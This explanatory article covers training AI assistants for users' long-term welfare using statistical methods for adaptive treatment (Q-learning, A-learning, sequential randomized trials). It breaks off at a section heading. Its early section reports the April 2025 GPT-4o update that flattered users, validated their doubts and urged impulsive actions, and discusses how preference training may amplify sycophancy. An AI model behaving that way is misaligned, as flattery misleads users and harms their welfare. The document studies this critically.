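# Optimizing AI assistants for users' long-term welfare with the statistics of adaptive treatment

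## Immediate approval, later welfare and the comparison with medicine

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that generate text, which their developers have trained to answer people's requests. Much of that training relies on judgments of single answers, made within moments of reading them. This is a reasonable test for a summary or a piece of code. But people also ask assistants about their health, relationships and long-term goals, and the value of those answers may not be clear for weeks. A delayed outcome is a measure of how a user is doing days to months after the conversations meant to affect that outcome. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, observe that existing reinforcement learning methods for language models account only for immediate preferences.

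Medical statisticians have long worked on a similar problem. A doctor treating a chronic illness changes the treatment in steps, watches the response to each, and learns only at the end how well the whole course worked. Statisticians have developed methods that use records of such courses to find good rules for adjusting treatment, and those methods might let assistants learn from delayed outcomes too.

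### How preference-based training works

Preference-based training adjusts a language model towards responses that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher at the time. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the last step the assistant writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Formally, training looks for the model π that maximizes

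E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. The second term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, π_ref, and β sets the price of moving.

Nothing in this expression refers to what happens after y. Reinforcement learning generally adds up rewards over a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Lambert points out that standard RLHF has no such sequence. The prompt comes from a dataset, the answer does not affect the next prompt, and each episode consists of one prompt and one answer. Developers can instead model a multi-turn conversation as a longer problem, but this only partly helps, because a rater who reads the whole conversation still does not know what the user did the following month.

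*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone whose romantic signals are ambiguous. The comforting reply is that the other person is probably just busy. Given once, that reply may be harmless, and a rater who sees only that exchange could well prefer it to a reply that asks why the question keeps coming back. Repeated over weeks, it can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation. The rating misses this harm partly because it is made too early, and partly because it applies to a single reply when the harm comes from the repetition.

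A similar gap appeared in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Its training had included an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the small number of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode can't isolate the effect of the added reward signal, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI suspected that they had acted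 together.

There is only limited evidence that raters simply like flattery and that models learn it from them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to score how far answers agreed with the user in three sets of human judgments. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in a set that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three sets, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. But it also appeared in Chatbot Arena when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the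 grader judged invalid, which are similar to those that come up in relationship advice. The margin for these claims was 23.4 points there and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement therefore depends a good deal on who is judging and what instructions they are given.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that most of the evidence that training strengthens flattery is observational, and that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the algorithm or their combination is responsible. The case for using delayed outcomes holds regardless of the cause, because even a rater who does not favor flattery cannot report an event that has not happened yet.

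### A mode optimized for later welfare

Anderson and colleagues propose that providers offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that is trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. The ordinary mode would stay unchanged for coding, summaries and other work that people can judge immediately. In the new mode, users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks problems through with them, or a coach that challenges them. If the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it. These choices are partly a response to the charge of paternalism, one of the main objections to the idea along with privacy.

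Some developers already state a similar aim. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, the company asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing and to encourage only the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This guides the model's judgment during a conversation but doesn't measure how the user fares afterwards. After the GPT‑4o episode, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. It wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are at least a later signal than immediate approval, but a user who comes back every week to hear that the other person is probably just busy would count as a success by that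 measure.

Anderson and colleagues describe three training signals that could replace the single rating, and they vary widely in how difficult they are to obtain. The easiest is a set of markers, drawn from psychological research on well-being, that a grader can score on one turn. In the romance case, a grader might check whether the reply helps the user live with the ambiguity instead of settling it too soon, invites the user to consider the other person's perspective, and distinguishes sympathy from endorsement. Such markers would fit into existing training with little change, but someone would first have to show that replies with these features lead to better outcomes.

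A predictive model would take more work. Developers would train it to read an unfinished conversation and estimate the eventual outcome, and the assistant would earn credit for answers that raise the estimate. Anderson and colleagues point to a technique called potential-based shaping, which gives this credit without changing which behavior is best. If Φ(t) is the estimate at step t, the assistant receives a bonus of Φ(t+1) − Φ(t) after each answer, in addition to the final reward. When later rewards aren't discounted, the bonuses over the whole course add up to the last value of Φ minus the first. If the designer fixes the last value at zero, this total doesn't depend on what the assistant did, so the bonuses only make the credit arrive earlier. Developers would still have to decide which outcome the model should predict.

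The most demanding option compares whole conversation trajectories. Training would favor a trajectory that ended in less regret or greater clarity over one that left the user wishing they had seen the truth sooner. This avoids having to work out which of forty replies made the difference, but it requires following up with users. The less demanding signals also require follow-up, because markers must be checked against later outcomes and a predictive model must learn from them. Anderson and colleagues argue for the mode but report no training run and do not estimate how many users would have to answer follow-up questions.

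### What to measure as welfare

Welfare means how well a person's life goes. In a study, it means only the scale or behavior that the researchers recorded, so the choice of measure matters. Anderson and colleagues suggest two established questionnaires for evaluation. The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people how far they agree with five statements about their life as a whole. The PERMA Profiler asks about positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The difference between the questionnaires reflects an old division in the psychology of well-being. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a division between hedonic measures, which concern satisfaction and pleasure, and eudaimonic measures, which concern growth, meaning and purpose.

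Alongside these, Anderson and colleagues want outcomes specific to the decision at hand, such as regret or progress towards a goal. Three months after the conversations about the romance, researchers might ask the user whether they regretted waiting, or had done what they said they wanted to do. A job, an illness or a birth usually changes life satisfaction far more than a series of chats does, so a general scale can miss an effect that a question about the decision would detect. But a question about the decision can miss changes in the user's wider welfare, since someone can be glad to have ended a relationship and still be lonelier than before.

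Mood at the end of a conversation is much easier to measure than later welfare, but it is a poor substitute. Anderson and colleagues give the examples of an athlete in hard training, who feels acute discomfort now but may be happier for it later, and a smoker who enjoys a cigarette while worrying about the habit. People also get used to improvements, so a better mood today may not last. In the romance case, the reassuring reply would score higher on a mood question every week, for the same reason that the rater preferred it. Trials with assistants have found that early appeal and later benefit can differ.

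A developer could have a model estimate a person's score from what they type instead of using the questionnaire. Mitchell and colleagues regard such estimates as weak approximations, tied to their context, unless researchers validate them properly. A user who never mentions feeling low may still feel low. Timing also matters, because ten references to depressive thoughts in one session may reflect curiosity about the subject, while ten spread over ten weekly sessions may point to something more serious.

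### Treatment in steps

*A scoping review of studies using observational data* (Mahar, McGuinness and colleagues, 2021) describes two medical problems of this stepwise kind. One is when to begin antiretroviral drugs for a patient with HIV. Doctors often decide by the patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, but the latest reading can mislead them if they don't consider whether the count has been stable. The other is how to prevent and treat graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted cells attack the body, after a stem-cell transplant for blood cancer. Doctors first choose a standard or an experimental preventive treatment. If the disease still develops, they choose a standard or an experimental rescue treatment.

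Statisticians write the two-step case as O₁ → A₁ → O₂ → A₂ → Y. Each O is what the doctor observes before acting, each A is the action, and Y is the final outcome. The points at which the doctor chooses an action are called decision points. The history at a decision point is everything recorded up to then, so the history at the second one consists of O₁, A₁ and O₂. A dynamic treatment regime, or regime for short, is a rule that gives an action for each history at each decision point. In machine learning, the same thing is called a policy. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2012) explains that the word "dynamic" is used because treatment depends on the patient's previous history. These terms apply to the romance case with little adjustment.

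| Term | Transplant patient | User asking about a romance |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point | Choosing prevention; choosing a rescue treatment if the disease appears | Each request for reassurance |
| History | State of the disease, earlier treatment, response to it | Earlier messages and replies, and what the user reports having done |
| Action | Standard or experimental treatment | Reassure, ask a question, or suggest talking to the other person |
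| Regime | Start with standard prevention; if it fails, use the experimental rescue treatment | Reassure once; if the same worry returns, suggest talking |
| Final outcome | Survival, for example | Regret three months later |

Statisticians compare regimes using potential outcomes, which are the results the same person would have had under each possible course of action. Suppose the assistant has two decision points and at each can either reassure the user or suggest a talk. This gives four possible courses, each with its own potential level of regret for this user. On a scale from 0 to 10, the levels might be 7 after reassurance both times, 3 after reassurance and then the suggestion, 4 in the reverse order, and 5 after two suggestions. Researchers can observe only the level for the course the assistant takes, and the other three are facts about what would have happened under the other courses.

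A regime also has a potential outcome for each person, which is the result if the assistant had followed the regime throughout. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) defines the optimal regime as the one with the best average potential outcome if the whole population followed it. Wang and Tom credit the statisticians Murphy and Robins with pioneering the field. Researchers can observe only one course of actions per person, so they have to estimate the average by comparing different people. That comparison is sound only under assumptions about how each person came to receive the actions they did.

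### Where the comparison strains

The first difficulty is defining the action. Wang and Tom assume a finite list of treatments at each decision point, but an assistant's reply is free text. Researchers can sort replies into types, as the table does, but a type such as "reassure" covers many different messages, some kind and some careless, whereas a drug comes in a known dose. This weakens an assumption that statisticians call consistency, that the outcome observed after an action is the potential outcome for that action, because the label no longer refers to a single action. Even with only three types of reply, ten weekly conversations allow 59,049 possible sequences.

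Patients in an HIV study broadly share an aim, so Y can be the same measurement for all of them. Users of an assistant want different things. One hopes the romance works out, while another wants to stop thinking about it. Mitchell and colleagues stress that a person's goals can also change considerably over months. Scoring everyone on life satisfaction gives a common scale but may miss what a particular user came for. Scoring each user's progress towards their own goal accounts for these differences, but it makes progress hard to compare between users, and advice given to users with easy goals will look better than it is.

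Assistant users also arrive without a diagnosis or a clear starting point. A transplant patient's record begins with a known disease and the date treatment started, and a clinical event marks the next decision. Someone who asks an assistant about an unanswered message may be idly curious or in real distress. In Wang and Tom's basic setting, every patient has the same decision points and nobody drops out. Assistant users come when they like and stop without explanation, sometimes because the problem has gone away.

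Even in medicine, these methods have had limited practical effect when the data come from ordinary care. Mahar and colleagues found 63 studies that used such data to look for good treatment regimes. Only 18 mainly aimed to answer a clinical question, while the other 45 mainly developed statistical methods and used a real dataset to demonstrate them. The reviewers recommended simple regimes, large and detailed datasets, and close work between analysts and people who know the condition to make the results more useful.

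## How Q-learning finds a rule from a delayed outcome

Researchers could in principle find the best regime by estimating the average outcome of every regime, but the number of regimes grows too quickly with the number of decision points. If an assistant chooses between two actions at each of two decision points, and the user may be in either of two states by the second, there are eight distinct regimes. With ten decision points of this kind, the number of regimes has 308 digits. Q-learning avoids this search by fitting one regression per decision point, starting at the last, where no later choices remain, and working back to the first.

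Murphy and Robins did much to bring this approach to medical data. *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Murphy, 2003) opens with Fast Track, a trial that aimed to prevent conduct problems in children. Counselors visited families at home and scored how well each family was functioning every semester. Families that scored 8 or less received 16 visits the next semester, those that scored 9 to 16 received 8, and those that scored higher received 4. The team did not give every family the most visits, partly because too much help might make families dependent. They had little to guide them in designing this rule, which is called a regime. Murphy showed how to estimate good regimes from records of what people received and how they fared. Her argument relies on a formula that Robins published in 1986, which expresses the average outcome under a regime in terms of such records.

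### One regression per decision point

For the two-step course O₁ → A₁ → O₂ → A₂ → Y, write H₁ and H₂ for the histories at the two decision points, and assume that a higher Y is better. The procedure begins with the Q-function at the second decision point, where Q stands for quality:

Q₂(h₂, a₂) = E[Y | H₂ = h₂, A₂ = a₂]

This is the average final outcome among people with history h₂ who received action a₂. Researchers estimate it with an ordinary regression of Y on the history and the second action. The best second action for a given history is the one with the highest Q₂, and its value is

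V₂(h₂) = max over a₂ of Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Statisticians call V₂ the pseudo-outcome. It estimates how people with this history would have fared on average if they had all received the best second action. Everyone in the data gets a pseudo-outcome, including those who actually received the worse action. It then takes the place of Y in the regression for the first decision point:

Q₁(h₁, a₁) = E[V₂(H₂) | H₁ = h₁, A₁ = a₁]

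This is an average over the states that the first action may lead to, with each state valued as if the next choice will be a good one. The resulting regime takes the action with the highest Q at each decision point:

d₁(h₁) = the a₁ that maximizes Q₁(h₁, a₁)

d₂(h₂) = the a₂ that maximizes Q₂(h₂, a₂)

With more decision points, researchers keep working backward in the same way, each time using the value from the following stage. *Who will benefit from antidepressants in the acute treatment of bipolar depression* applies the two-stage version in a reanalysis of data from a randomized trial.

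Some studies also measure an outcome Y₁ partway through. For these, *Optimising dynamic treatment regimens using sequential multiple assignment randomised trials data* gives a formula in which the first regression predicts Y₁ + V₂(H₂) instead of V₂(H₂) alone. For an assistant, whether to include Y₁ depends on what researchers count as welfare. If they score users only at the end of three months, a miserable first month doesn't lower the score of a user who has recovered by then.

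### A worked example

Suppose a user writes in week 0 about a romance that has gone quiet. A coin toss decides whether the assistant reassures the user (R) or challenges them (C), for instance by asking why the question keeps coming back. In week 4 researchers record whether the user is progressing, meaning that they have done something about the situation, or stuck. A second coin toss then decides between R and C again. In week 12 the user fills in a life-satisfaction questionnaire, and their score, rescaled from 0 to 100, is the delayed outcome. The numbers below are invented.

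| First action | State in week 4 | Share of users | Mean score if second action is R | Mean score if second action is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Progressing | 60% | 60 | 62 |
| R | Stuck | 40% | 40 | 44 |
| C | Progressing | 50% | 70 | 50 |
| C | Stuck | 50% | 30 | 56 |

An analyst who ignores the second decision would compare the average week-12 scores after each first action. Since the second action was a coin toss, each state contributes the midpoint of its two scores:

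After R: 0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 42 = 53.4

After C: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 43 = 51.5

Reassurance looks better. Q-learning starts instead from the last two columns and takes the higher score in each row as the pseudo-outcome, which gives 62, 44, 70 and 56. The first-stage averages are then

After R: 0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 44 = 54.8

After C: 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 56 = 63.0

The challenge now scores more than eight points higher. The best regime is to challenge the user in week 0, then in week 4 reassure them if they are progressing or challenge them again if they are stuck.

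The one-stage comparison is misleading because the outcomes it uses to compare first replies also depend on a second reply chosen by coin toss. After reassurance, the choice of second reply changes the outcome by at most four points. After a challenge, it changes the outcome by 20 points for users who are progressing and 26 for those who are stuck, and the coin toss gave half of them the wrong reply. The figure of 51.5 correctly describes how users fare when a challenge is followed by a random second reply, but nobody would want to deploy an assistant that chose its second reply at random.

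Judging the first reply by the user's state in week 4 would not help either, because more users are progressing after reassurance. *Developing adaptive interventions for adolescent substance use treatment settings*, a study protocol, notes more generally that choosing whatever helps most at each stage ignores any delayed benefits of earlier decisions. The four possible fixed scripts average 52.0 (R then R), 54.8 (R then C), 50.0 (C then R) and 53.0 (C then C), so the gain to 63.0 comes entirely from adapting the second reply to the user's state.

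Putting both actions and the week-4 state into a single regression would hide part of the first reply's effect, because the reply works partly by changing the state. It can also create a false effect. Suppose users with supportive friends make progress whatever the assistant does, while the others make progress only if the assistant reassures them. Then every progressing user in the challenged group has supportive friends, but only some in the reassured group do. If supportive friends also raise life satisfaction, a comparison of progressing users will favor the challenge even if the first reply has no effect on the final score. *Adaptive Antiretroviral Therapy Adherence Interventions for Youth Living With HIV*, the protocol for a trial of text-message and phone support, warns that this bias can arise even when the trial randomizes every action, so it plans two backward regressions instead.

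### The Q-learning of reinforcement learning

Computer scientists use the same name for a different procedure, which *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* credits to Watkins's work of 1989. A program takes an action a in state s, receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′, and adjusts its estimate a little:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

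Here α sets the size of the adjustment and γ sets how much later rewards count. Both procedures rest on Bellman's equation, which defines an action's value by what follows it when later choices are the best ones. The incremental version learns over many steps, often while the program is still acting, and normally uses one Q-function for every step, assuming the current state contains everything relevant. The statistical version works on a finished dataset, fits a separate regression for each decision point and can use the whole history. This suits a study in which each person supplies one short sequence of decisions. Researchers who apply Q-learning to text usually mean the incremental version.

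### What the data must satisfy

The regressions describe people who received certain actions. Using the results to predict what would happen under a regime requires three assumptions.

Consistency requires an action to mean the same thing in the data and in later use, which is difficult when the action is free text. One solution is to define the action as an instruction to a particular model. "Challenge" then covers any reply that model writes when the developer instructs it to challenge the user. The estimate applies only to that instruction and that model, since a later version might write harsher or gentler challenges. Wang and Tom also require that one person's outcome not depend on the actions other people receive. This condition would fail if both people in the romance were asking the assistant for advice.

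Sequential ignorability means that, given the recorded history, each action is independent of how the person would fare under the alternatives. Murphy points out that this is easy to misread, because it allows for unrecorded causes of the outcome. For example, a user's real distress may well affect their satisfaction in week 12, but the assumption still holds if that distress influenced the assistant's reply only through recorded messages. The assumption holds by design when a coin toss decides each action, but in ordinary usage data it can fail in many ways and no test can verify it.

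Overlap requires that every action the regime would take had some chance of occurring in the data:

P(Aₖ = a | Hₖ = h) > 0

where a is the regime's action for history h. If an assistant never challenges users who mention depression, its logs hold no evidence about what a challenge would do for them. The regression will still produce a number, by extrapolating from other users, and nothing in the number itself shows that it is a guess. Developers may also have good reasons to rule out an action for certain histories, such as challenging someone in a crisis. They can remove it from the options for those histories before the analysis, and overlap then has to hold only for the actions that remain. The result is the best regime among the permitted ones.

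Even when all three assumptions hold, the regime is optimal only among rules that use the recorded history. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) shows that a regime correctly learned from a large, perfectly run trial can still do worse than doctors, who may notice something about a patient that the dataset leaves out. The regime in the worked example could likewise do worse than an ordinary assistant, because it uses only the first reply and a label with two values, while the assistant reads the entire conversation.

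Their solution follows the human decision-maker until switching to the learned regime becomes more beneficial, and treats the human's choices as extra information about the patient. This requires a record of what the doctor would have chosen, which sequential trials do not normally keep. Laurendeau and colleagues also doubt that doctors would report their preferences reliably if an algorithm kept overruling them. An assistant's usual choice is easy to record, because developers can have the model draft its ordinary reply before a coin toss decides which reply to send.

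### When the outcome model is wrong

In the worked example, researchers can simply take the average in each cell of the table. Real histories contain too many variables for that, so researchers must assume a form for the regression. With a = 0 for reassurance and a = 1 for a challenge, any Q-function has two parts:

Q(h, a) = m(h) + a · C(h)

The baseline m(h) is the expected outcome after reassurance, and the contrast C(h) is how much a challenge raises or lowers that outcome. Only the sign of C matters for choosing an action, but standard Q-learning models both m and C, and an error in either can make the learned rule wrong.

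Suppose the analyst of the romance study assumes that the contrast in week 4 depends on whether the user is progressing or stuck, but not on the first reply. Among progressing users, the true contrasts are +2 after reassurance and −20 after a challenge, and the regression combines them into a single estimate of −8.0. Among stuck users, the true contrasts are +4 and +26, and the estimate is +16.2. These errors enter the pseudo-outcomes used for week 0, so reassurance scores 59.0 as a first reply and a challenge scores 57.6. The estimated regime therefore starts with reassurance. Its true average is 53.6, more than nine points below that of the best regime. The trial was perfectly randomized, and a larger sample would not have corrected the error.

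Even if the model at the last stage is correct, the model at the stage before can be wrong. If the contrast is a straight line in O₂, the pseudo-outcome, m(H₂) + max(0, C(H₂)), bends where the best action changes. Its average over the possible values of O₂ is a curve in the earlier variables. Analysts commonly fit a straight line at that stage anyway, and with more decision points the mismatch carries back to earlier stages. Murphy makes the related objection that modeling each Q-function separately implies hidden restrictions on how people's states develop between decisions. These restrictions can be surprising and are difficult to check.

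Wang and Tom show the effect of a wrong baseline in a simulation based on HIV treatment. The correct rule was to treat a patient at the first decision point if their CD4 count was below 250, and at the second if it was below 360. Patients with low counts were more likely to receive treatment, and the true baseline was not a straight line. In repeated samples of 1,000 patients, Q-learning with straight-line models estimated the cut-offs at 199 and 319 on average.

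One patient in a smaller sample of 500 shows how such an error can affect the analysis of the first decision. The patient had a count of 331 at the second decision point, received treatment, as the correct rule recommends, and finished with a count of 898. In that sample, Q-learning had estimated the second cut-off at 312, so its rule was not to treat this patient, and it passed a pseudo-outcome of 725 back to the first decision point.

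### A-learning and weighted regression

Advantage learning, or A-learning, also works backwards but focuses on the contrast between actions. Murphy's own method is a form of A-learning that models the regret, which is the amount of outcome lost by taking an action instead of the best one. In the worked example, challenging a progressing user for the second time has a regret of 20. Robins published a related method in 2004, and Moodie, Richardson and Stephens (2007) showed that Murphy's model is a special case of Robins's.

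The contrast-based form needs a model of C and a model of π(h), the probability of a challenge given the history. It usually includes a rough model of the baseline as well. At the last decision point, researchers choose C so that

Σ g(H) · [Y − A · C(H) − m(H)] · [A − π(H)] = 0

where the sum runs over all the people in the data and there is one equation for each feature g(H) in the model of C. The first bracket is what remains of a person's outcome after subtracting the supposed effect of the action and the baseline. The second is the difference between the action and its predicted probability. If C is right, the remainder should have no connection with which action the person happened to get, so the products cancel out.

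If C has the right form, this works when either m or π is correct, so the estimator is doubly robust. In an experiment the researchers set π, so they know it exactly. Their model of the baseline can then be poor, but they still need the right form for C. A-learning would not have fixed the analyst's mistake in the romance study, because that mistake was in the contrast.

A-learning also builds the pseudo-outcome differently. It keeps each person's actual outcome and corrects it only if the action was not the best one:

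V = Y + [d(H) − A] · C(H)

A stuck user who received two challenges keeps their own score. A stuck user who received a challenge and then reassurance, and scored 30, is given 30 + 26 = 56. In the HIV example, A-learning estimated the second cut-off at 353, which also meant treatment for the patient with a count of 331, and it passed back that patient's actual result of 898.

Wallace and Moodie developed dynamic weighted ordinary least squares, a simpler alternative that is also doubly robust. It uses the same kind of regression as Q-learning but weights each person, for example by |A − π(H)|. Suppose users with a certain history had an 80% chance of reassurance and a 20% chance of a challenge. Each reassured user gets a weight of 0.2 and each challenged user a weight of 0.8, so the two groups count equally at that history. Errors in the baseline model are then less likely to be mistaken for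 an effect of the reply. These weights balance the groups within a regression, unlike the importance weights researchers use to evaluate a new policy on old conversations.

In Wang and Tom's simulation, both methods recovered the cut-offs almost exactly, at 249 and 359. With 1,000 patients, the A-learning rule made the right choice at both decision points for 98% of test patients, compared with 92% for Q-learning. This difference had little effect on average outcomes, because most of the wrong choices were for patients near a cut-off, for whom the two options were almost equally good.

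This protection makes A-learning's estimates less precise. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* compares the two methods in simulated studies of 200 people with one decision. When all the models were right, Q-learning estimated one part of the contrast 174% more efficiently, but the regimes performed similarly, with Q-learning's achieving 97% of the best possible average outcome and A-learning's 95%. When the baseline model was badly wrong, Q-learning's regime did about 10% worse than A-learning's. A-learning looks like the safer default for an assistant whose developers randomize its replies and therefore know π.

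Another response is to use a more flexible model, which makes fewer assumptions but needs more data. Wang and Tom tried a method that learns the contrast as a decision tree. With 1,000 patients, it was right at both decision points 94% of the time, better than Q-learning. With 500, it was right 90% of the time, slightly worse than Q-learning. A flexible model of whole conversations would have to learn far more than one of CD4 counts.

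### When two actions are nearly tied

The pseudo-outcome uses the higher of two noisy estimates, which is too high on average. Suppose 800 users take part in the romance study. About 240 of them receive reassurance first and make progress, and 120 of these then get each second reply. If scores vary between users with a standard deviation of 20, each group's average has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the two replies are equally good, with a true mean of 60, the higher estimate will average about 61, and that extra point raises the score for reassurance in week 0. If the true means are 70 and 50, the better reply almost always gets the higher estimate and the bias disappears.

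The size of the bias therefore depends on how close the two actions' true effects are, which the researchers do not know. The usual confidence interval assumes that estimates follow a bell curve centered on the truth. Near a tie, this assumption is false even in large samples, and the interval may contain the truth less often than it should. The standard bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on samples redrawn from the same data, can fail for the same reason. A tie at the second decision point does little harm to that decision, since either action will do, but it can make the confidence interval for the first decision unreliable. This problem is likely to be common for assistants, because many pairs of reasonable replies will differ little in their effect on someone's life three months later.

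Wang, Chakraborty and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian Machine Learning for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Ordinal Outcomes*, separate two sources of uncertainty in the pseudo-outcome. Researchers can only estimate which second action is best, and they never observe its result for people who received the other one. Murray and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method in 2018 that accounts for both. It draws many plausible versions of the second-stage model and finds the best action under each. People who received that action keep their actual outcome, and the method draws a plausible outcome for everyone else before fitting the first stage again. The spread of the first-stage results then reflects uncertainty about the second stage. Wang and colleagues extended this method to outcomes in ordered categories and applied it to a two-stage trial of help for smokers. The outcome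 was how many of the six months each person had gone without smoking, grouped into three levels.

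## Trials that randomize the same person repeatedly

Q-learning assumes sequential ignorability, which researchers can guarantee by randomizing the action at every decision point. A sequential multiple assignment randomized trial, or SMART, randomizes each person two or three times, usually weeks apart, and the options at a later stage can depend on how the person has responded so far. A micro-randomized trial randomizes each person tens to hundreds of times, typically to decide whether to send a phone prompt.

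### A SMART for children who speak few words

*Adaptive Intervention for School-Age, Minimally Verbal Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Kasari, Shire and colleagues, 2025) reports a SMART with 194 autistic children, aged roughly five to eight, who used fewer than 20 words. Therapists worked with each child at school four days a week for 16 weeks. For the first six weeks, the trial randomly assigned each child, with equal probability, to one of two teaching methods. Structured teaching (Discrete Trials Training) breaks communication into small steps, teaches each one directly and rewards the child for completing it. It is close to what autistic children usually receive. In play-based teaching (JASP-EMT), an adult models communication during shared activities and responds naturally when the child communicates.

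After six weeks, the therapist rated each child's improvement on a seven-point scale. Children with one of the two best ratings counted as early responders and the rest as slower responders. The trial then randomized every child again. Early responders continued as before, with or without a therapist also training their parents at home. Slower responders either continued as before or received a combination of the two teaching methods.

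A SMART's embedded regimes are the complete rules that its participants can end up following. This trial had eight:

| First six weeks | Then, for early responders | Then, for slower responders |
|---|---|---|
| Play-based | Continue | Continue |
| Play-based | Continue | Combine both methods |
| Play-based | Add parent training | Continue |
| Play-based | Add parent training | Combine both methods |
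| Structured | Continue | Continue |
| Structured | Continue | Combine both methods |
| Structured | Add parent training | Continue |
| Structured | Add parent training | Combine both methods |

Two of the eight regimes continue the same teaching for every child, so they are fixed treatments. The other six adapt to the child's response. The romance example had the same structure.

The main outcome was the number of times a child spontaneously spoke to someone to share or ask for something during a 21-minute recorded session in week 16. The scorers did not know which treatment the child had received. Children averaged 11.2 such utterances at the start. By week 16, those who had started with play-based teaching averaged 14.5, and those who had started with structured teaching averaged 16.6. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 6.2 more utterances with a structured start to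 2.0 more with a play-based one. The team had designed the trial to detect a difference of 13, because it did not consider smaller differences clinically meaningful.

Kasari and colleagues had predicted that the best regime would start with play-based teaching, add parent training for early responders and combine methods for slower responders. It ranked seventh of eight, with an average of 13.6 utterances. The regime with the same second-stage choices but a structured start had the highest estimate, 18.9. The lowest, 12.1, was for the regime that starts with play-based teaching, changes nothing for early responders and combines methods for slower responders. The interval for the difference between the highest and lowest, −0.3 to 13.9, just includes zero. The highest of eight noisy estimates is also likely to be too high, for the same reason that Q-learning's pseudo-outcome is. The team calls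 the study an optimization trial, meaning that it looks for a promising regime, which a separate evaluation trial would then need to test.

### What the design can compare

A SMART can compare the first-stage options, the second-stage options for a given kind of responder, and whole regimes. The first comparison averages over a second action chosen at random, which is why it went wrong in the romance example. It may also have hidden an interaction between the two stages in the autism trial. Among slower responders, combining the two methods seemed to help those who had started with structured teaching and to hold back those who had started with play-based teaching. The estimated interaction was 3.5 utterances, with an interval from 0.1 to 7.0.

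Judged by the week-6 ratings alone, play-based teaching would have looked like the better first method. Early response was 8 percentage points more common after it, although the interval ran from −6 to 22. Kasari and colleagues suggest that starting with structured teaching may prepare children for play-based teaching, or may help the therapist learn what a slower child needs. Either benefit would come later, so the week-6 ratings would miss it.

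Comparing whole regimes uses the data efficiently because each child counts towards more than one. For example, an early responder who started with structured teaching and whose parents then received training fits two of the eight regimes, which differ only in what they prescribe for slower responders. Each regime's estimate therefore draws on about 49 of the 194 children, rather than the about 24 it would have if the children were divided into eight separate groups.

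Many SMARTs randomize only some participants a second time, and the analysis then needs weights. In an earlier trial that Kasari and colleagues describe, all the children received play-based teaching, and half also had a speech-generating device from the start. Only children who started without the device and progressed slowly were randomized again, to either extra sessions or the device. Suppose 100 children start without the device, 40 progress quickly, and 30 of the 60 slower ones then receive it. The regime "start without the device and add it if progress is slow" fits 70 of these children. Slower children make up 43% of the 70 but 60% of the original group, so a plain average would be too optimistic. Analysts correct this by dividing each child's contribution by the probability of being assigned the treatments that child received. The probability is 1/2 for the quick children and 1/4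 for the slower ones, so each slower child counts twice as much as a quick one.

Sequential ignorability holds in the autism trial because the second assignment depended only on the first teaching method, the response rating and chance. Overlap also holds, but only for the options each child could have been assigned. No slower responder received parent training alone, so the trial provides no evidence about its effect on them.

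Researchers can also use Q-learning to look for rules more detailed than the embedded ones. Kasari and colleagues plan to examine whether a child's play and social communication at the start should determine the first method, and whether the decision to train parents should depend on their expectations.

A regime can adapt only to information collected while it is in use. In the autism trial, the therapist's week-6 rating was part of the treatment, separate from the outcome scored by outside assessors. An assistant that changes its approach in week 4 would need a sign of progress that ordinary users provide. If the trial used a long questionnaire to distinguish users who were progressing from those who were stuck, users of the finished product would have to answer the same questions.

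The ranking of regimes also depends on which outcome the researchers measure. Two of the eight regimes in the autism trial differed only in the first method. Both made no change for early responders and combined methods for slower responders. The regime with a structured start ranked best of the eight on the number of different words children used, but worst on the time they spent engaging with a caregiver on their own initiative, at 25% of the session. The regime with a play-based start ranked worst on words and best on engagement, at 36%. In a trial of an assistant, life satisfaction and progress towards a goal could easily conflict in the same way.

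### Shifting the odds during a trial

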